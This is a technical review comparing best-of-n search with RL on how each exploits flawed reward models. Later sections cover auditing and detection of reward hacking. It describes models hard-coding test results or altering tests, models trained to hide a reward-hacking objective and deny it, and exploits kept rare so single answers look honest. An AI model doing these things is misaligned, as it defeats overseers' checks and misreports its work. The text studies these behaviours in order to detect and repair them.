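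The signal can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. With the strong verifier, the signal was still improving at the last checkpoint, so a developer following it would have continued training, even though judges without the rubric already preferred the original model.

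## Experiments that compare the two kinds

People who ask whether search or training exploits a proxy more could have any of three experiments in mind:

- Search against imitation: one system searches with the proxy, and the other copies good behaviour without ever using the proxy.
- Search against RL: one system searches with the proxy, and the other trains on it.
- Search against distillation: one system searches with the proxy, and the other learns to reproduce what that search selects.

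Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment compared search with imitation. The cloned policy opened the drawer every time, and hard search with the human-labelled reward model never did. But the two systems differed both in when the optimization happened and in whether they used the proxy. The same is true of Khattar and colleagues' comparison between a robot that picks the best of 75 movements and one that makes the only movement its policy proposes. Such results show whether a proxy is good enough to search with, but not whether training on it would have worked better. Only the comparisons with RL and with distillation use the same proxy on both sides.

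### One reward model, optimized both ways

Gao and colleagues ran the RL comparison in 2022. They needed the true score at many points, and human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

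They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ and by RL, and recorded the gold score of its answers. The RL algorithm was PPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy, and most runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averages 0.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold scores closely followed two formulas:

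$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}n} - \beta_{\text{bo}n}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization drags it down. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the base policy's score at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes about 2.7 times that distance to return to the start. At twice the distance of its peak, the RL curve still has 61% of its gain, while best-of-$n$ has lost all of its own. So if the formulas hold that far out, RL gets worse more gradually after its peak. (The RL formula can't be right very near the base policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives Gao's team tried predicted new data less well.)

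Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats from the base policy. They then ran best-of-$n$ with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats from the base policy, and the formula still described the gold scores.

Better proxies raised the peak gold score under both methods. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance at any size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times changed nothing, but using four times as many comparisons made a large difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a better score and gained less, but it didn't exploit the proxy more. The gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same for both policies, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

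Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not change the gold score, so it amounted to stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model therefore makes errors too, and a proxy trained on its labels may share them. Neither curve can show overoptimization that exploits errors the two models share.

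### What to hold equal

Comparing two methods requires choosing a point at which to match them, and that choice largely determines which one looks worse. Gao and colleagues tried two matching points.

RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its best gold score, and far more to lose it again. Best-of-$n$ always draws from the base policy, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In RL, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. A developer can therefore quadruple the KL divergence in RL by training for about twice as long, whereas quadrupling it from best-of-1,000 would require roughly best-of-50-billion.

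Much of the KL divergence in RL may be unrelated to the score. Suppose RL teaches a policy to open every answer with a greeting that the base policy uses once in 1,000 answers, and changes nothing else. If neither score depends on greetings, both stay the same, but the KL divergence rises by $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the total for best-of-1,000. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, even though it gives clean curves within each one.

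The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy score. RL has a larger gap between proxy and gold score at first, so it needs a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-$n$. Its gold score later reaches a higher peak than that of best-of-$n$.

| What the comparison holds equal | Result in Gao's experiment | Which method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | RL gains more slowly and declines later | Best-of-$n$ for small amounts, RL for large ones |
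| Average proxy score | Similar curves, with RL behind at first and then ahead | Best-of-$n$ under light optimization, RL nearer the peak |
| Each method stopped at its own best point | RL has the higher peak | RL |

The proxy score is the fairest of these measures for a question about Goodhart's law, because both methods optimize it. But it is an average, so policies with the same score can behave very differently. For example, if the base policy averages 0, two policies could both average 1, one by writing answers that each score 1 and the other by writing ordinary answers 90% of the time and an exploit that scores 10 the rest of the time. RL is more likely than best-of-$n$ to produce the second policy when the exploit starts out rare, because a larger score margin makes RL learn the exploit faster but makes no difference to best-of-$n$.

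Researchers can compare the methods at their best points because they can use the gold model to find where each one peaks. A developer who has only the proxy can't locate the peak and may stop optimizing at any point.

Theorists often use another measure, the win rate, which is how often an answer from the optimized policy beats one from the base policy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that best-of-$n$ gets the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also finds it optimal on a win-rate measure, if the developer picks the right $n$. But the same paper points out that true performance can still rise and then fall as $n$ grows, so a method can have the best win rate for its KL divergence and still overoptimize.

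*Revisiting* proposes penalizing the policy for straying too far from the base policy, using a measure other than KL divergence. In the simplest case, the optimal policy samples from the base policy's answers and keeps only those that score above a cutoff. This is a quantilizer, which Taylor had reached by asking how to limit hidden harm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for soft best-of-$n$, finding that the near-optimality of best-of-$n$ depends heavily on the quality of the proxy and that softening the choice helps most when the proxy is poor.

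### Human judges, and later work

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had found the same similarity at equal proxy score two years before Gao's paper, using human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained reward models on tens of thousands of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimized against these models with PPO, at several strengths of KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$, for $n$ up to 2,048. At a given average reward, human labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, and the PPO policies were further from the starting policy in KL divergence.

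This is the only one of these comparisons where people judged both methods, but unfortunately the paper reports it in a single sentence and doesn't show the data. The published plots can't replace the missing data because the PPO plot uses an earlier version of the reward model. That plot does show the familiar pattern, where people liked the summaries more under light optimization and less under heavy optimization. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

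Their reward models made errors that apply to almost any post, so search and training can both exploit them. In one test, the researchers took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the spoiled version about two thirds of the time. The larger one, with 6.7 billion, got this right in three cases out of four, but it was less reliable at telling a post's title from the same title written twice.

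Gao's team ran these experiments on older models of the GPT-3 generation, with only two policy sizes and short answers that had no reasoning steps. Later studies have mostly confirmed the results for one method at a time. Khalaf's and Yu's teams saw true quality rise and then fall under best-of-$n$. Rafailov's team found that Gao's RL formula also described policies trained by DPO, and Mahmoud's team saw the same decline in RL against a weak verifier. Each team used different proxies and a different measure of true quality, so their results can't be compared to rank the two methods.

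In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models like the five that Bakshi and Bose trained, would help under both search and RL. *Whether or Where?* (2026) credits them with showing that ensembles reduce some kinds of overoptimization. Yu and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. They also raise a practical objection, that organizations typically train one reward model per domain because of the cost. Errors shared by all the models in an ensemble probably limit it under RL, as they do under search.

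According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), moving the reward model from training to run time does not avoid its errors. In the survey's account, best-of-$n$ worsens the problem that RL has with a misspecified reward, and a larger $n$ may worsen it further. This fits the evidence so far, in which RL and best-of-$n$ exploit the same reward model to a similar degree for the same gain in proxy score. The clearest difference is how far each method can easily raise that score.

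### A perfect ranking helps search more than RL

The same proxy can suit one method better than the other. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that puts every pair of answers in the right order, is always optimal for best-of-$n$ but can be worse for RL than a much less accurate one.

If the reward model orders all answers as the true score does, best-of-$n$ always picks the candidate with the highest true score. No other reward model could choose better from the same candidates, and adding candidates never lowers the true score of the answer it picks.

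RL also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because each training step changes the odds between two answers according to the difference in their scores. Even if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, training can be slow if the large differences in score occur only among answers that the policy almost never writes, and all the answers it is at all likely to write get nearly the same score. In the earlier example of idealized training, an exploit with a lead of one point took 69 steps to reach half of all answers. An answer with a lead of 0.001 points would need about 69,000 steps.

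Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how much a reward model's scores vary among a policy's own answers to the same prompt, and show that the time needed to improve the true score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to language models in general, but the theorem comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models applies only to a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer. Both results assume exact gradients, which real training doesn't have.

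Their experiments suggest that the effect is real anyway. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, by RL for six passes through the prompts. A high-quality reward model stood in for the true score, as in Gao's setup. Five proxies differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers and how much from an existing dataset. A further reward model had the true ranking but compressed gaps. These are some of the reward models, with accuracy measured on the policy's own answers and on answers from the dataset:

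| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| The true score itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the true score itself. After one pass, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true score, while its accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. (These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to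 have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative sign doesn't mean much.)

None of this is a Goodhart failure in the usual sense, because the compressed reward model slowed the policy's learning but didn't mislead it. With longer training, the less accurate proxies lost their advantage because the true score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking. Bakshi and Bose's planner had the same problem with reward models that did well on labelled pairs but badly on the planner's own proposals.

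The choice of reward model can make either search or RL look better in a comparison. Misranking the top answers hurts best-of-$n$ even when their scores differ only slightly, whereas RL is affected little by small scoring errors and strongly by large ones. The results of a study that tests only one reward model therefore reflect how that model's particular errors affect each method, as well as the methods themselves.

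### How much search RL is worth

Several studies have measured how many candidates best-of-$n$ needs to match a policy trained by RL. They used checkers that are close to the true objective, so they measure how powerful each method is, not how prone it is to Goodhart failures.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using the fraction of tests that a program passed as the reward. They then measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts solved a problem, which is the success rate of best-of-$k$ with a perfect checker:

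| | One attempt, CodeContests | 128 attempts, CodeContests | One attempt, LiveCodeBench | 128 attempts, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After RL | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |

RL improved the results of a single attempt but slightly worsened those of a large batch. It concentrated the policy on solutions it already found fairly often, so the policy almost never produced some correct but unusual ones. Bagirov and colleagues cite similar findings by Yue and colleagues (2025) on maths, coding and visual reasoning, where the untrained policy overtakes the trained one once both get enough attempts.

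The number of samples needed to match an RL-trained model varies enormously. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the comparison for programs that draw graphics, using an early checkpoint of the RL run as the baseline. It estimates that this checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match later ones, against 100 to 1,000 in Yue's maths results. The estimate extrapolates from straight lines fitted to the difference between curves, so it could easily be off by a factor of ten. Even so, a thousand steps of RL achieved a result on this task that no practical amount of sampling from the baseline could match.

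If the checker is flawed, an RL run that does as well on a task as best-of-a-million sampling may also bring out exploits that best-of-100 would almost never return, provided they come up during training. RL that narrows a policy also has a smaller benefit. A program that samples 128 answers from the policy will get less varied answers, and so perhaps fewer exploits that RL hadn't already reinforced.

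Bagirov and colleagues train a policy for use with search by rewarding it for the best of $k$ attempts instead of the average. This improved the best-of-$k$ score by up to 3.7 percentage points. With a flawed checker, such training could produce a policy that exploits the flaw only rarely. An exploit that appears in 3.5% of answers will turn up at least once in 128 attempts 99% of the time. Training would do little to make the exploit more common than that, and anyone reading single answers would usually see honest ones.

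### Robots and learned models

In robotics the proxy is often a learned estimate of future reward. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, compared an ordinary policy network with a stronger optimizer on simulated robots. The ordinary network maps the robot's state to an action in one pass, which the paper calls "direct amortization" (not to be confused with direct optimization). The stronger optimizer proposes an action, computes how the estimated reward would change if the action changed, feeds that back into the network, and repeats, usually five times, before the robot moves. It is a learned function that also uses the proxy at run time, so it falls between amortized and direct optimization.

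The stronger optimizer overestimated value more than the one-pass network did. Errors in a value estimate are largest where the robot has little experience, and an optimizer that can search over actions will more often choose one whose value is overestimated. The overestimation can also reinforce itself, because the training targets for the value estimate depend on the actions that the policy chooses.

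The usual defence against overestimation is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate, which equals their average minus one standard deviation. Marino and colleagues subtracted 2.5 standard deviations instead, and the overestimation shrank. They stress that the problem affects any improved optimizer, not just theirs.

The stronger optimizer matched or beat the ordinary network on actual reward in every environment tested. It probably helped that the value estimate wasn't fixed. When the robot tries an overrated action, the real reward it receives corrects the estimate. A frozen reward model in best-of-$n$ or RL gets no such correction.

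Marino and colleagues also swapped in a different value estimate after training, and their optimizer immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the new estimate. The one-pass network can't do this because it doesn't use the estimate when it acts. The optimizer would follow a worse estimate just as quickly.

#### Planning in a learned model, or training in one

Many robots use a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen after each action. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that search through imagined futures when choosing an action from methods that train a policy on imagined futures in advance. The proxy and its errors are the same in both. According to another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), a prediction error can spoil a planner's choice of next action, while training on imagined futures passes the error into the policy and the value estimate,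 where it can affect many later choices. Some systems, such as DayDreamer, keep collecting real experience with the latest policy and learn from its mistakes.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows that deeper search increases the harm from some of these errors. It adds errors to a fixed world model and varies only how far ahead a planner looks, with depths of 1, 2 and 4. Errors about things that can't affect the decision did no harm at any depth, even when they were large. Errors about things that can affect it did more harm the deeper the planner looked.

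In this key-and-door task, the agent rarely picked up a key during the 12,000 random moves used to train the model, so the model never learned what carrying one does. Planning failed with this model but succeeded with another whose errors were random noise with the same average size. Giving key and door events more weight in training cut the relevant error to a third and produced the best of the learned models, with a success rate of 79%. A world model's average error is evidently a poor predictor of how safely one can search in it.

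Systems that combine a trained policy with a planner need a rule for when the planner should overrule the policy. *Second Thoughts* (2026) addresses the problem that the highest-scoring plan may score well only because of a prediction error. Its method predicts several runs of the policy's own actions from the same starting point and compares the planner's alternatives with them, so a plan's high score counts for little if the policy would do as well. The method equalled or beat the strongest competitor on 15 of 18 simulated control tasks.

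An older experiment in games, *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023), also found that planning at run time could improve on training alone. The size of the improvement depended on the opponent, the game and the accuracy of the world model. Both papers support combining the two kinds of optimization, but they measure success at the task, which can improve while the planner and the policy each still exploit the model's errors.

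### Policies distilled from the search

Distillation gives the cleanest comparison in principle, because the policy's target is exactly what the search returns. It also avoids the extra computation that best-of-$n$ needs at run time. Bagirov and colleagues review several methods from 2024. Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, trains the policy to minimize the Jeffreys divergence between its answers and those of best-of-$n$. Amini and colleagues estimate how the reward model's scores are distributed and update the policy to fit. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains the policy to prefer the best of several answers to the worst, much as IPO does.

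The choice of loss affects how often the trained policy writes exploits. The Jeffreys divergence adds the KL divergences in both directions. One direction penalizes the policy for rarely writing something that best-of-$n$ often returns, and the other for often writing something that best-of-$n$ rarely returns. For the exploit that the base policy writes once in 1,000 answers and best-of-100 returns 9.5% of the time, the loss is lowest when the trained policy also writes it 9.5% of the time, and higher at 2% or 50%.

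A policy that imitates best-of-$n$ well should be about as safe as the search it copies, and safer than one trained hard by RL on the same reward model, because RL can keep optimizing past the point where best-of-$n$ stops. Training on pairs of best and worst answers may give less protection. Rafailov et al. found with DPO and similar methods that a policy can satisfy a loss based on differences between answers while shifting probability to answers that were never compared.

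A policy distilled from best-of-$n$ could differ from its teacher in two ways. Like any policy trained in advance, it mostly won't exploit reward model errors that affect only a new prompt. But after learning an exploit on some prompts, it may use it on others where the reward model would have rejected it. The first effect would make exploits less frequent and the second more frequent, and there seems to be no published measurement of either. A fairly simple experiment would run best-of-$n$ and its distilled copy on the same new prompts, using one base policy and one flawed reward model with known exploits, and count how often each exploit appears. Adding a policy trained by RL to the same average proxy score would cover the remaining comparison.

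## Which failures are easier to notice and undo

At equal proxy score, best-of-$n$ and RL exploit a reward model to a similar degree, so the better argument against trained policies may be that their exploits are harder to catch and fix. That depends on whether the developer has a record of the candidates and their scores, whether a single output looks odd, whether the routine quality check reveals the problem, and whether anyone can remove the fault without retraining.

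### A record of candidates and scores

Search creates this record as it runs. Best-of-100 scores a hundred answers before returning one, and keeping them takes only storage. Bakshi and Bose's planner scores 256 plans at each of the 150 steps in a robot-arm episode, or 38,400 plans in all. If an answer turns out to be bad, the developer can look up which answers it outscored. Such a record showed that Yu's reward model ranked a correct answer about hamsters 976th of 1,000.

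Bakshi and Bose also knew the true return of every plan, so they could locate the fault fairly precisely. They divided the gap between the planner's return and the cloned policy's into several parts, including the gain from choosing among the 256 proposals and whatever happens after the 20 steps that the planner looks ahead. On the drawer, the gain from choosing, summed over an episode, was −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 with the true reward. With either set of labels, the planner was picking plans worse than the average proposal. On the plate, its choices were better than average over 20 steps, and the robot lost its return later.

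A trained policy returns its first sample, so there are no rejected candidates to compare it with. The developer can draw more samples, but this helps less as training continues. If the policy writes an exploit in 52% of its answers, as in the earlier RL example, eight samples will nearly always include answers with and without the exploit. If it writes the exploit in 99.9% of its answers, all eight will contain it 99% of the time.

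The comparisons did exist during training, because methods like GRPO score several answers to every prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that relied on them. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. To find out why, staff compared outputs from RL training that contained these words with outputs on the same tasks that didn't. One reward stood out because it tended to favour the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. It was meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select.

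A trained policy can also have a record, but it is in the training logs, which only the developer can read, if anyone kept them. A network that searches internally, as the Sokoban agent seems to, leaves no list of candidates, so researchers had to train probes to find its plans.

### One output on its own

Search has less of an advantage when it comes to noticing failures. Best-of-$n$ can only return an answer that the base policy might have written, so its exploits tend to look like ordinary answers. The wrong laundry answer, for example, was long and had neatly numbered steps. If a planner leaves the drawer shut, the failure is obvious, but it would be just as obvious with a policy trained by RL. The exception is a search with no base policy, which can end at a string of nonsense that anyone would notice.

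A learned exploit may be hard to see in any single response, so people may have to count across many responses to notice it. OpenAI remarks that one goblin in one answer "could be harmless, even charming". The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and even that didn't look especially alarming at the time. Staff later found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

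The padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment are similar. An explanation that cites eight facts when three decide the matter looks thorough. In the two main runs with the sufficiency score, the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. A plot of citations during training would have clearly shown the rise within the first third of the run.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) measured how much better language models detect exploits when they can compare a batch of records than when they see one at a time. The study used 517 records of a coding agent's work, which Claude wrote and three software engineers checked. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained an exploit. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on batches, on a measure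 that penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms. The models did better when more of the batch was honest. They had more trouble with exploits that one can recognize only by understanding the task than with those visible in the code's form, whereas people handled both well.

This favours search when the exploit is rare in the base policy. If best-of-100 returns an exploit that the base policy writes once in 1,000 answers, nearly all of the other 99 answers will be honest, which is close to the best case in Deshpande's experiment. At the end of a long RL run, by contrast, almost every answer in a batch is an exploit. The experiment's records didn't come from a real search, so the size of the benefit for search is a guess.

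### The routine quality check

Developers can check a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs before deciding whether to search against it or train on it, so an error that the check misses can harm the results of either method.

The drawer is the clearest example for search. The reward model got 88% of held-out pairs right but could barely rank the planner's own proposals. Bakshi and Bose repeated the test with a reward model that uses camera images instead of the exact positions of the arm and drawer. It got 87% of held-out pairs right, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for the original.

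Wan and colleagues trace the problem to where the test cases come from. When a verifier filters recorded demonstrations or ranks finished policies, nobody produced the candidates by optimizing its score. Its errors then tend to average out, so its average accuracy is a reasonable guide. When a verifier supplies a training reward or decides at run time whether a robot may act, an optimizer produces the candidates and is in effect searching for the verifier's errors. One small region of wrongly high scores can then make the verifier useless. Even with a milder change of source, one robot verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between recorded video and video of the same tasks generated by a world model. Wan and colleagues found no shared benchmark that measures how easily an optimizer can exploit a robot verifier.

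Search failures can also go unnoticed, even with a complete log. The log contains the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates a plan, that plan will look good in the log.

Asking a person to check the rankings can also fail, and Bakshi and Bose work out when. Let $J$ be the true return of a proposal, $e$ the reward model's error on it, and $u$ the error of the person doing the checking. They assume that neither error is correlated with $J$ and that all the quantities are roughly normal. The check then makes the reward model look better than it is exactly when

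$$\operatorname{Cov}(e,u) > \sigma_J\left(\sqrt{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_u^2}-\sigma_J\right),$$

which is about $\sigma_u^2/2$ when the person's errors are small. If the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the left side is zero and the check errs on the side of caution. But it doesn't take much overlap to reverse this. If the true returns and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the person's errors have one of 0.5, a correlation of 0.24 between the two sets of errors is enough. A person who also labelled the training data may well exceed that, which fits what happened when one researcher both labelled the drawer data and ranked the proposals.

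Routine checks do no better on trained policies. OpenAI says that no drop in an evaluation score or jump in a training metric pointed to the goblins. In one of Arunkumar's replication runs, the verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly perfect scores throughout, but the policy's true score ended 0.094 below that of a policy trained on the exact score. Padding caused about the same loss in the matching run.

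A check can also raise a false alarm. Arunkumar's team used a language model as the verifier. Before training, it gave the policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, so the team expected the policy to exploit it. But in their test on prepared explanations, the verifier ranked the worse explanation higher only 9% of the time, and the policy ended with a true score of 0.865, nearly the same as the 0.871 it reached with exact scoring. The verifier's ranking errors were therefore a better warning than its average score. Since best-of-$n$ also depends on ranking, a developer can run the same test before a search.

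### Auditing for unknown exploits

If no metric changes and there are no rejected candidates, somebody has to examine the trained model without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked teams who knew nothing about it to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique from the 2025 paper has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to leave out of replies.

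Sheshadri's team wanted an audit they could repeat, which is hard with human auditors because they can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. The team built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected test results when it can't solve a programming problem. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the target and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

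The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal numbers did worse than the best tool, although some beat ordinary chat on the easier targets.

The agent often had the evidence but didn't use it. When it investigated the model that hard-codes test results, one tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool pushed the target's internal numbers towards honesty, which made the target output false confessions. The agent then investigated faults that didn't exist, and it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with that tool.

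The success rate depended heavily on how the target was trained. Averaged across all tools, it was 51.3% for targets that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for targets that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. A policy learns an exploit in RL from its own actions, so the models trained on examples are probably the closer match. But most RL runs don't include training to hide the exploit, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours taught by narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually. It is therefore hard to tell whether the success rate for a real exploit would be higher or lower.

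### Detecting known exploits

Detection is much easier when the developer knows what kind of exploit to expect, since a classifier can learn from examples. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) recorded the activations of a model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, and of a control version, as each generated text. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features, processed these recordings. A classifier then used the features to estimate whether a text was a hack.

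Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *HACKTRACE* that the labels in that work record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text contains an exploit. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained a detector on 133,009 of them and tested it on the rest. They labelled an attempt as a shortcut if its final files contained one, such as an altered test or a hard-coded output, even if the shortcut had failed. Including failed shortcuts mattered. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits gave a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem in only 13% to 65% of pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

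On the same kind of comparison, over all the test problems, the main detectors got these results:

| What the detector uses | Pairs in the right order | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the attempt | 78.5% | 36 ms |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 98.5% | 1 ms |
| Internal numbers from when the model wrote the code | 98.7% | 3 ms |
| Internal numbers and file features together | 99.7% | 8 ms |

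The file features did better than the internal numbers when the model could edit the tests, but worse when it couldn't. The internal numbers are also available before the model finishes writing.

These results look better than they would in ordinary use. The model was prompted to pass the tests by any means necessary, and without such encouragement it cheated in about 1% of attempts. Suppose the combined detector still caught 99% of shortcuts and flagged 1% of honest work, as Jiang and colleagues report at a strict setting. Out of 10,000 attempts with 100 shortcuts, it would flag 99 shortcuts and 99 honest attempts, so half of its alarms would be false. The study covers only two small models, and nobody has deliberately tried to fool the detector.

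Signs of exploitation in the text a model writes, including its reasoning, can become less reliable once training penalizes them.

A detector works on a search's output as well as on a trained policy's. But if a program uses the detector to filter best-of-$n$ candidates, the detector becomes part of the score, and increasing $n$ will turn up more of the exploits it misses.

### Removing the fault

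A developer can weaken or stop a search by changing one setting. Bakshi and Bose tested best-of-$n$ on the robot arm with a verifier trained on 500 pairs. Picking the best of 16 noisy actions scored 530 on the drawer and 375 on the plate, while taking a single noisy action scored 755 and 878. Setting $n$ back to 1 would immediately undo the loss without changing any weights. Replacing the verifier also works, since one trained on 2,000 pairs beat the single noisy action at every $n$ they tried.

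Turning down the search also gives up its benefits. The cautious rule that fixed the drawer failure scored only 357 on the simulated cheetah, where hard search with the true reward had scored 980. The developer also has to know that something is wrong before turning down the search, which is hard to tell with the drawer's reward model.

The goblins show what it can take to remove a fault in the weights. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the Nerdy personality the following March, after launching GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblin mentions. The habit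 remains in the weights, and OpenAI's post includes a command for running the model without the instruction.

Removing the reward wasn't enough because the habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced it. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Goblins are easy to name in an instruction and easy to filter, but both remedies would be much harder to apply to padding an explanation with irrelevant facts, which has no characteristic word. This is one company's account of a mostly harmless quirk, and it doesn't include how much work the repair took.

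Retraining with a detector is another option, though the evidence is about preventing cheating rather than repairing a model that already cheats. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus $\lambda$ times the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1. Without the detector term, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were cheats. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, this fell to 1% to 5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%.

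Smaller penalties did much less because cheating still got more reward than failing honestly. A shortcut that passes the tests and has the maximum detector score gets a reward of $1-\lambda$, while an honest failure gets about 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, about the same as with no penalty.

When a system combines a trained policy with search, the search can make a learned fault worse or largely cancel it. The RL policy in the earlier example writes an exploit in 52% of its answers. Best-of-4 with the flawed reward model returns the exploit about 95% of the time, and switching off the search brings that back to 52%. If the developer instead repairs the reward model so that it ranks the exploit below every honest answer, best-of-4 returns the exploit only when all four answers contain it, which happens $0.52^4$ of the time, or about 7%. With 16 candidates,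 it would happen about three times in 100,000. The repair removes most of the fault without retraining the policy, but only if the policy still writes honest answers fairly often. If it writes the exploit 99.9% of the time, best-of-16 with a perfect reward model still returns it in 98% of cases.
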